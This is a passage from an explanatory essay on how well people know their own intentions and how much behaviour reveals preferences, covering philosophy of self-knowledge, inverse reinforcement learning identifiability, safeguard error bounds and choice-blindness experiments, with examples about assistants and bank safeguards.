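Paul allows that people can also learn what they intend from habits and norms, and that a decision doesn't guarantee an intention. The MIT handout gives a history of not following through as one thing that can outweigh a decision. The man who decides each evening that he will only look in at the bar has 25 years of such history. He may be right about what he has just decided but wrong to infer that he intends to leave. For most people, though, when they don't carry out a decision, it means only that they changed their mind.

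Someone who can't tell what they intend can settle the matter by deciding now, but they then learn only their new intention, not any they had before. So if a program asks "Did you mean to delete this folder?" an hour after the deletion, a user who doesn't remember the moment may answer by deciding whether they want the folder.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers doubts that people have a special method for knowing their own intentions. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people learn about their own attitudes with the same ability they use to work out what others think. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he explains that only the evidence differs. Each person alone can hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images, but they still have to interpret them as they would a friend's remark.

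He offers an explanation for why this does not feel true. When a friend's remark is ambiguous or may be insincere, listeners slow down and consider what else it could mean. But he suggests that people automatically assume they are in whatever state of mind they think they are in, so they accept their first interpretation of themselves and never notice that they made one.

Carruthers's main evidence comes from studies in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own thoughts. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Students led to think they chose freely report weaker opposition afterwards, or even support. Those who think they had little choice report the same opinion as before. If they are first asked how important the issue is, the free-choice group say it matters little, and then report that they are as opposed as ever.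 Carruthers argues that they pick whichever answer makes them feel better about the essay. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying and should feel worse.

In a published comment on the article, another philosopher objects that interpretation needs a starting point. To learn that saying "fees should not go up" in inner speech is a sign of believing it, a person seemingly needs another way to check what they believe. Carruthers could reply that people need not learn this link, since he allows that the assumptions they use to interpret themselves may be innate.

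The tuition studies are better evidence about opinions than about decisions. They show students misreporting an attitude they have held for weeks, when they have a motive to revise it, but they don't show students being wrong about having just agreed to write an essay. Carruthers has a separate argument about decisions. Vierkant explains in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* that Carruthers thinks people never acquire an intention consciously, even when they state it in inner speech. On this view, "I'll take the Tuesday flight" is at most a sign of what the traveller has unconsciously decided.

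Paul answers this with her comparison with promising. On her account, the traveller's thought need not report an earlier decision, just as the words "I promise" do not report an earlier promise. Paul adds that even if people could observe only inner speech and imagery in themselves, they could still have reliable and authoritative access to their intentions. They would have a kind of evidence that others normally lack, and it would usually be enough.

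Paul and Carruthers both think that people interpret themselves, and Carruthers accepts that people's reports about themselves are generally reliable. They disagree about whether a person's private evidence can include the decision itself. Paul's position seems more plausible for simple choices, because it is hard to say what more the traveller would have to do to decide on Tuesday. If she is right, people can speak with authority about their decisions without observing their own minds directly. Even if Carruthers is right, asking someone what they have decided is usually a good way to find out.

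### Four things a person might know

Suppose that Nadia tells an assistant to cancel her gym membership. "Nadia knows what she wants" could mean that she knows any of these things:

- **What she has decided.** She has decided to cancel.
- **Why.** She says that the gym is too expensive. She also stopped going after an embarrassing class, and may or may not realise that this influenced her.
- **What she is in fact bringing about.** The button that the assistant presses for her only pauses the membership, and payments will resume in March.
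- **Which unconsidered outcomes she would reject.** A real cancellation would also end her son's swimming lessons, which run on the same account. She has not thought about the lessons and would never agree to lose them.

The accounts differ in how much of this they cover.

| Account | What she has decided | Why | What she is in fact bringing about | Unconsidered outcomes she would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
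| Anscombe | Yes | Yes, the reason she acts on | Only when the action succeeds, and not always then | No |
| Moran | Yes, by making up her mind | The reasons she takes to favour it | No | No, until she considers them |
| Byrne | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paul | Yes, from her decision | No | By inference, which may be wrong | No |
| Carruthers | Usually, by interpretation | By interpretation, with no special authority | No | No |

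The optimists' view is most open to challenge when it covers people's reasons for acting. Nadia can say with authority which reasons for canceling she thinks are good, but whether the cost or the embarrassing class led her to cancel is a question about causes. Experiments in the tradition of the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, and later studies of choice blindness, test how well people answer such questions. A safeguard can often work without the reason, although an assistant would need it before suggesting a cheaper gym.

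What Nadia is doing depends partly on the gym's website. In earlier work that Schwenkler summarises, Paul argues that people infer what they are doing from what they intend, together with background knowledge that conditions are favourable. Nadia's inference is reasonable but wrong. On Anscombe's account, too, she cannot know that she is cancelling, because she is not cancelling anything. The assistant can read the page behind the button, so it may be better placed than she is to know what she is doing.

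Paul's method starts from a decision, and Byrne's starts from a belief about what one will do. Nadia has neither when it comes to the swimming lessons. She could predict that she would refuse to lose them, but her sister could make the same prediction on much the same grounds, and people are sometimes wrong about how they would react.

If Nadia had already decided never to let anything interrupt the children's lessons, she could state that policy with full authority, and it would rule out many outcomes she had never pictured. This is an advantage of asking users for general limits in advance. But she has to have thought of the limit, and a new case may make her reconsider it. For example, she might not mind a week's gap if the lessons then moved to a nearer pool.

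### From authority to instructions

People's authority over their decisions does not guarantee that they can tell a system what they want. Suppose Nadia never deceives herself, remembers every decision she has made, knows all her reasons, and puts them into words perfectly. She tells the assistant that she has decided to cancel because of the cost. Everything she says is true, but the assistant still has not learned that the button only pauses the membership, or that she would refuse to end the lessons.

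So the inference fails even on the most generous assumptions. People have first-person authority over what they have settled, but their plans are partial, so this authority leaves out much of what they would accept or reject. It also doesn't extend to what a button does. User intent includes more than Nadia could report simply by knowing her own mind.

This gives Buterin's claim about access some support, though in an unexpected way. Nadia would give a firm answer about the lessons as soon as anyone mentioned them, so they are not buried in her mind. But she might not yet have an answer about a surprise exit fee, as with the restaurant deposit.

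Before it acts, the assistant can help by describing what will happen. Once Nadia hears that the button only pauses her membership and that cancelling would end the lessons, she can decide about both, and she will know what she has decided. But the assistant has to know which consequences to mention. Cancelling might also delete her workout history, end a discount at the café and free her locker for someone else. Nadia's authority over her decisions does not help the assistant choose among these, because she has not yet decided anything about them.

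## Formal results on what behaviour can reveal

An assistant that cannot ask Nadia about her gym membership can still observe how she uses it. Economists and computer scientists have proved results about how much an observer can learn from behaviour. Sometimes the observer has too little data, and collecting more will help. In other cases, what they want to know is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data could determine it uniquely.

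### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

A walker leaves an office for either a café or a bank. Based on the walker's past habits, an observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to the café and 0.3 to the bank. Both routes begin on the same street, so seeing the walker take that street doesn't change these probabilities.

At the corner the walker turns left. Suppose that someone going to the café turns left with probability 0.9, and someone going to the bank does so with probability 0.1, perhaps to avoid roadworks. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action given that goal:

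- Café: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Bank: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The café's share of the total is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95, so one informative step revealed more than the whole length of the street.

The observer still doesn't know why the walker is going to the café. Someone who wanted a coffee, a chat with a friend or a job there would have taken the same walk, so seeing it doesn't change the relative odds of these purposes. And if the walker is going to the pharmacy next to the café, the observer will be confident and wrong, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a goal that was not on the observer's list.

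In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. In their model, people usually take efficient routes, with some lapses, which determines how probable each step is given each goal. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot, which they described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

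People rated goals A and B about equally likely while the alien's route was the shortest way to both. Once the alien had passed the wall and stepped towards one goal, people were no longer uncertain. They also took account of routes the alien had not used. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, and the alien walked round the wall anyway, they thought B less likely.

The most successful version of the model, in which the alien occasionally changed its goal, correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average ratings. A crude rule based only on the alien's latest step reached 0.96, so the correlations barely favour the model. Better evidence for it comes from the trials in which the latest step fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. Participants took the earlier route into account in these trials, which the model predicts and the crude rule cannot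 explain.

These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's guesses, not how often the guesses are right. The experimenters also made the task much easier by marking the possible goals. Baker and colleagues call goal inference an ill-posed problem, which people can solve only because they already know a lot about what others tend to want.

Goals may also be easier to infer than the values behind them. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), programs that tried to infer both from sequences of behaviour extracted information about motivations 6.1 times as efficiently as information about belief systems. They failed to recover 83.7 per cent of the information about belief systems. The experiments could not show whether the behaviour lacked that information or the programs had failed to find it, and settling that kind of question takes a proof.

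### Different rewards, same behaviour

"Reach the café" is an all-or-nothing goal, but people usually trade one thing off against another. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer these trade-offs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of a person or program and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

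Suppose a commuter takes the 7:40 train every morning, and it is both the fastest and the cheapest. A reward for speed and a reward for saving money each explain this behaviour perfectly. A thousand more mornings with the same timetable would not help an observer choose between them. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to take any other train.

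Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention and doesn't show that the chosen reward is the true one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead calculated a probability for every possible reward. This represents the uncertainty explicitly but can't remove it. If two rewards make all the observed behaviour equally likely, their relative odds remain the same as in the prior, as they did for the café and the bank along the shared street.

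Later researchers have described exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart. They model the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a list of situations and available actions with the probability that each action leads to each next situation. The person discounts the future by a factor β, a little below 1, for each step of delay. Take any reward r(s, a) for doing action a in situation s, and assign an arbitrary number h(s) to every situation. Then define a new reward:

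r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

The new reward adds a bonus for heading into a situation and takes it back when the person acts there. Over a long series of steps the bonuses cancel, apart from −h for the starting situation. That term doesn't depend on what the person does, so r and r′ rank every plan in the same order and produce the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity comes from the model itself, so a better estimation method can't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and identifies a second source of ambiguity, which is that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for anything the person never encounters. The business owner in the earlier example had approved only small invoices, so those approvals gave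 no evidence about an invoice for £9,000.

Inverse reinforcement learning is still useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' preferences among routes, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. When conditions stay the same, it hardly matters which of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour a program has found, because they all recommend the same action. When conditions change, they can recommend different actions. If the railway makes the fastest train the most expensive, the commuter who values speed will keep taking it, while the one who values money will switch to another. Safeguards exist largely for unusual situations, where the ambiguity is most likely to matter.

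### Assumptions that single out a reward

A person's behaviour gives an observer too few numbers to determine the person's reward function. Suppose a person faces 10 kinds of situation, with four possible actions in each. Four probabilities per situation fully describe their behaviour, but these must add up to 1, so only three are free. The observer therefore has 30 independent numbers, while the reward function has 40, one for each action in each situation. The observer is 10 numbers short even if they already know how the person discounts the future and what the person expects each action to lead to.

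Economists often make up the difference by assuming they know the reward of one action, called an anchor, in each situation. This removes 10 unknowns and leaves 30 rewards, which they can work out from the behaviour. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of online serial fiction in which the researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story receives nothing from it afterwards. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they looked forward to the next one.

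A wrong anchor can't be detected from the data, because the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. But its rewards are wrong, and its predictions for new conditions may be wrong too. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with a trivial estimate that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone orders tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee 20 per cent, the reward is log 0.8 for tea and log 0.2 for coffee. This estimate fits any behaviour because it only restates the probabilities as logarithms, so a good fit is no evidence that a program has learned what a person wants.

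Observing the person in different conditions is a safer remedy, since it adds evidence instead of an assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The new timetable provides the second environment for the commuter. But the proof assumes that the reward stays the same while the environment changes, and that people choose in a particular, slightly random way that favours better options. The first assumption fails if the commuter gets a pay rise in the week the timetable changes.

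### A reward and its opposite

All these methods assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They explained behaviour in terms of a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

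Suppose that a customer orders coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

- The customer likes coffee and is good at getting what they like.
- The customer hates coffee and is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what they most dislike.
- The customer has no preferences and orders coffee automatically.

The second explanation generalises. If a planner p and a reward R together produce the observed behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative, because the two reversals cancel. Changing the menu won't help in the way the new timetable did, because the coffee lover and the anti-rational coffee hater will make the same choice from every menu. Asking the customer won't help either if the planner also governs what they say, since someone who reliably acts against their own interests will also give the wrong answer.

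Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and their result holds for any programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The explanation with no preferences is among the simplest. The two also argue, less formally, that the true explanation must be long because human biases are complicated. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include details like these.

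They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as acting sensibly, which they call normative assumptions, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They do not consider the problem hopeless, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

This removes most of the difficulty in the coffee example, because anyone designing a safeguard can assume that customers who order coffee usually want it. More ordinary failings are harder to deal with. The man who goes into the bar every evening, intending only to look in, may enjoy staying until closing time and be fooling himself when he says otherwise. Or he may want to go home and be bad at leaving. Both explanations fit 25 years of evenings, and neither treats him as absurdly irrational. If his bank offered to decline card payments at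 the bar after nine o'clock, the block would frustrate him under the first explanation and help him under the second. To choose between them, the bank has to judge whether his words or his habits are the better guide to what he wants.

Some choices do not express a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect data on preferences often force people to choose between options they cannot compare. People may first rule out the options they think are clearly worse, then choose among the rest by some secondary rule or at random. If the wedding guest picks the flight with a night in Madrid only because the page is about to time out, a program that infers she prefers Madrid records a preference she does not have. The results on rewards do not cover her case, because they assume that a definite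 reward exists.

### Acting on an incomplete answer

An assistant may be able to act well without knowing exactly what a user wants. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence so far. New evidence can only shrink this set. For each possible action, they find the reward in the set under which that action would turn out worst, then choose the action whose worst case is least bad.

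Suppose that an assistant has to book the commuter a train under the new timetable and cannot ask. Booking the fast, expensive train would leave a commuter who values speed with no regret and one who values money with 10 points of regret. The slow, cheap train would do the reverse. A third train, with a moderate speed and fare, would leave either of them with 4 points. The assistant should book the third train because its worst-case regret is lowest, although neither commuter would have chosen it. Lazzati and Metelli call this lowest worst-case regret, here 4 points, the uninformativeness of the evidence for that task. If the figure is small, a designer can let the assistant go ahead without knowing what the user wants; otherwise, the assistant needs more evidence first. The method is cautious by design, so it will sometimes give up a lot to guard against a reward that hardly anyone has.

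Knowing the reward is not always enough to predict what someone will do, because their choices also depend on their beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems. In its main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments so that as many patients as possible do well. It has learned correctly that treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of its patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The AI might believe that treatment 1 will work for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, or it might believe that treatment 1 will work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. Both sets of beliefs match everything the AI has done and seen so far, but they lead to opposite prescriptions.

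Past behaviour still limits what such a system might do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues derive exact bounds on how strongly it could prefer one option to another, and in some cases these rule an option out. The bounds tighten if the system has learned from several environments. But if something has changed and the observer has no idea how, past behaviour rules out nothing. The proofs assume a system that does the best it can by its own beliefs, which describes people only roughly. The same difficulty arises on a small scale with the user who clicked "Remove" without realising that it would also delete the online copy. An observer who knew that the user wanted to keep the photo, but not what the user believed about the button, would have predicted the click wrongly.

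### The lowest error rate a safeguard can reach

A safeguard only has to sort proposed actions into intended and unintended ones, which does not require a whole reward function. The signals available to it set an exact limit on how well it can do this.

Let s stand for everything the safeguard can observe about an action. Among the actions that come with the same s, some fraction P(intended | s) are intended and the rest, P(unintended | s), are not. The safeguard cannot tell these actions apart, so it has to apply the same rule to all of them. If it blocks them, it is wrong about the intended ones. If it allows them, it is wrong about the unintended ones. The best it can do is make whichever error is rarer. Blocking some of them at random does not help, because the resulting error rate is an average of the two and cannot be lower than the smaller. Adding up over all the signals, and weighting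 each by how often it occurs, gives the bound:

lowest possible error rate = the sum over s of P(s) × min(P(intended | s), P(unintended | s))

Suppose a bank sees 1,000 transfers that it cannot tell apart, and 20 of them are unintended. If it allows them all, it misses those 20, and if it blocks them all, it stops 980 that were intended. No rule can average fewer than 20 errors, a rate of 2 per cent. A more intelligent program would do no better with the same signals, because they are identical for intended and unintended transfers.

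Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a related result for a system that does not know how common each case is. If two situations leave identical records but the user wants an action in only one of them, the system must block the action with the same probability q in both. It is wrong with probability q when the user wants the action and 1 − q when they don't, and one of these must be at least a half. A longer record does not help if it would be the same in both situations.

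### Costs decide the rule

The rule with the fewest errors is often the wrong one to use, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose each miss loses $10,000 and each false block costs $50 in delay and staff time. Allowing the identical transfers has an expected cost of 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 per transfer. Blocking them has an expected cost of only 0.98 × $50 = $49 per transfer, even though it makes 49 times as many errors.

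In general, blocking is cheaper when the chance that an action is unintended exceeds

cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

Here the threshold is 50 / 10,050, or about 1 in 200. If a miss lost only $1,000, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 21, and the bank should allow the transfers, at an average cost of $20 each instead of $49 for blocking them. The bank would reverse its policy even though it had learned nothing new about its customers. A safeguard can therefore block a payment without any insight into what the customer meant, because the stakes may be high enough to justify stopping 49 people who meant it for each one who did not.

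The $50 figure is somewhat doubtful. It might be reasonable for an occasional delay, but a bank that blocks every transfer of a common kind no longer offers that service, and its customers will leave. The cost of a false block also varies widely between customers, and could be far more than $50 for someone about to complete a house purchase.

The calculation shows how a safeguard can be useful without solving the problems of inverse reinforcement learning. The bank only needs to know what fraction of transfers with given signals are unintended, not what any customer values, and it can estimate that fraction from later complaints. The estimate will be too low if some victims never notice or never complain. For a kind of transfer the bank has never seen, it has no complaints to count and must rely on assumptions.

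### New signals

The bound applies to a fixed set of signals, so lowering it requires new ones. Suppose the bank starts recording whether each transfer comes from a device the customer has used before. Of the 1,000 transfers, 100 come from new devices, and 18 of these are unintended. Of the 900 from familiar devices, two are unintended.

The lowest possible number of errors is still 20. Most transfers from new devices are intended, so the rule with the fewest errors still allows every transfer. But the bank can now block the 100 transfers from new devices and allow the rest. The 82 false blocks cost $4,100 and the two misses cost $20,000, for a total of $24,100, about half the $49,000 cost of blocking everything. A signal can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't lower the minimum error rate.

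The bank could also create a signal by asking the customer. If all 980 customers who intended their transfers said yes, and 18 of the other 20 said no, the minimum number of errors would fall from 20 to two. The remaining two might sincerely say yes because they believe they are paying Bob when the address belongs to a thief. Asking takes up customers' time, and real answers would not separate the two groups as cleanly.

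## Experiments on how well people report their own choices

When a bank asks "Did you mean to make this payment?", it relies on self-report, which is what a person says about their own intentions, reasons or choices. Psychologists test self-reports by setting up choices about which they know something the chooser may not. They have mostly asked people why they chose something and less often what they chose, but people are better at reporting what they chose than why.

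### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by at a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

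In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make "Tide" more likely. Across eight such hints, the average frequency of the hinted answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost none of the students gave the word pairs as a reason, although they could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

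Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by observing how they chose. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties. Carruthers makes a broader claim of the same kind in his interpretive account.

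If this is right, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's judgments as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would influence them.

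The readers' reports were very accurate for one rating, the applicant's intelligence. They correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the details, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' reports correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

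### What the early studies leave open

Nisbett and Wilson raised several of the objections themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper who mentioned the knit was not simply wrong. The researchers had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would misjudge what influenced them, although they predicted the effects no better than their participants did.

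A harsher critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that the original researchers reviewed earlier work selectively and that their own data could reflect demand characteristics, cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter expects. It also criticises the comparison with outsiders, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. A reader who remembered being impressed by the academic record would agree with an outsider who merely guessed that it mattered. Critics who reanalysed the data from the job application study found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

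The question was also unusually hard. To say how much the spilled coffee changed her opinion, a reader had to know what she would have thought without it, and she had read only one version of the application. The experimenters could calculate the effect by comparing groups, but no reader could observe it. The studies are therefore good evidence that people misjudge what influenced them, but weaker evidence that they don't know what they were thinking at the time.

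These experiments are weaker still as evidence about intentions. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They add that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. For example, someone could be wrong about why she is cancelling her gym membership and still know that she has decided to.

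### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking and detergent studies show errors only in groups. If the word pair raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, nobody can tell which students it influenced. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observe that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had devised a method that could detect such errors in individuals.

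In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of these rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face.

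Excluding two people who had seen how the trick worked, there were 354 swaps. Participants caught only 46 of them (13 per cent) at once. Counting those they reported or picked out in interviews afterwards, they caught at most 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People caught more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but still no more than 27 per cent at the time.

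Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason for their choice. This seems to be confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or choices. A few described the original face instead, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that explanations of real choices are often invented too, since the two kinds of explanation were so hard to tell apart.

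The experimenters called the effect choice blindness. People also failed to anticipate it. When the experimenters described a study with secret swaps to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have spotted the change.

The method depends on people knowing what they want at the moment they choose. The experimenters could say they had handed over the wrong photograph only because they assumed that participants had pointed to the face they preferred. Participants seem to have failed to verify afterwards that they had received the one they chose. This still casts doubt on confirmation screens, which depend on the same kind of check and usually appear only a few seconds after the user has chosen.

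### Noticing without saying so

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran the task on a computer, without card tricks, and swapped the picture in eight of 30 rounds. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant explained the choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the experimenters told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet.

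In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 of the 138 swaps that they had clearly let pass. The ten people who had said nothing throughout picked out as many of the swapped pairs as everyone else did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, so by their own account they were playing along, not confabulating. People who mentioned some swaps but not others usually explained their silence by saying they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

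The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original study, and its results were much less clear. The 23 participants mentioned 60 per cent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. More than a third of the pairs they picked out as swapped had not been. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that people had noticed about 65 per cent of the swaps they did not mention. But this figure averages 83 per cent for photographs and 29 per cent for faces, so it is a poor estimate for either.

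People also don't always remember accurately what they noticed. When the experimenters in the face study asked whether anything had seemed special, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps. After hearing the explanation, all 22 who answered said they had noticed them. Some probably had, but others may have believed so only in hindsight. Hindsight can't explain most of the photograph results, because 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before anyone explained them.

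The pupil measurements support the idea that people were surprised. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary round, even when the person said nothing. The crucial cases are the very few swaps that people neither mentioned nor identified later. The photograph experiment had usable pupil recordings for only 16 of these, from 11 people, too few to tell whether their pupils reacted. In the face experiment, pupils did widen in such cases. These participants may have noticed the swap and then forgotten it, or their eyes may have reacted to something they were not aware of. An earlier team that found a similar reaction attributed it to mental effort.

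People are also more likely to speak up when they have less trust in whoever is running the task. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave 77 students a computer version of the task with a button marked "I chose the other card". After the first of three swaps, some of the students saw a fake Windows error, and an actor who behaved either competently or incompetently came in to fix it. At the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent actor pressed the button, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error.

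The effect faded quickly. By the last swap, the figure for the incompetent condition had fallen to 30 per cent, about the same as for students who had seen no error. In a second experiment, with 41 students, a waiting-room conversation beforehand raised doubts about the laboratory. In a third, with 442 people online, a welcome message did so. In both, people with doubts reported more swaps at first, but the difference soon disappeared. They were also slightly more likely to press the button when nothing had changed, so the doubts may have made them more willing to complain without making them better at noticing swaps.

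Choice blindness is therefore probably weaker than the original 13 per cent suggests, though nobody knows by how much. The newer experiments used computers and more obvious swaps, whereas the original used a card trick, which gives people a good reason to doubt their memory of a stranger's face. The stakes were also trivial. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of swaps.

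A safeguard that relies on users to object to altered transactions can fail because they don't notice the change, or because they notice it but blame themselves. Better displays could help users notice changes. To help users who blame themselves, a system could make it easy and normal to say that something looks wrong, for instance by offering "This isn't what I chose" next to "Confirm".

### A test that people passed

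Most of these experiments were designed to expose errors. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead asked how accurately people can describe an ordinary decision in which they weigh several features. Their paper, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States.

In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The experimenters told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not warn them they would have to describe it. Afterwards, each person rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In a third study, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

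To check the ratings, the experimenters needed to work out from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. The standard model gives each attribute a weight w and a score x, and adds up the products:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

For example, suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen, has a value of 0.715. A smaller home with a perfect kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 1, has a value of 0.575, so this person should choose the large one. A computer can find the weights that best fit 100 such choices.

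Working out from people's choices how they weigh different attributes is a small version of the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The experimenters could get a usable answer because they fixed the list of attributes, varied them widely and assumed that each person used one of a few simple methods throughout. Some of these methods were shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or counting all the important attributes equally. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full model with graded weights. Research in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people look less self-aware than they were.

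Participants described their own weights well. The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the film study. The task was easy for about half of the people choosing homes, who relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Without them and the people who chose films by one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

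People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

The last two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test for awareness. Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights. The original participants described their own weights more accurately, even though they had received no such bonus. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

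| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| People describing their own weights | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Observers who had seen all their choices | about 0.63 | about 0.32 |

People passed this test, which is harder than the one in the job application study, where the outsiders had seen nobody's choices. They may not have relied on introspection alone, since someone who has always hated small homes could answer from that knowledge without recalling how they made these particular choices. For a safeguard, it hardly matters where the answer comes from, because the person is worth asking in either case.

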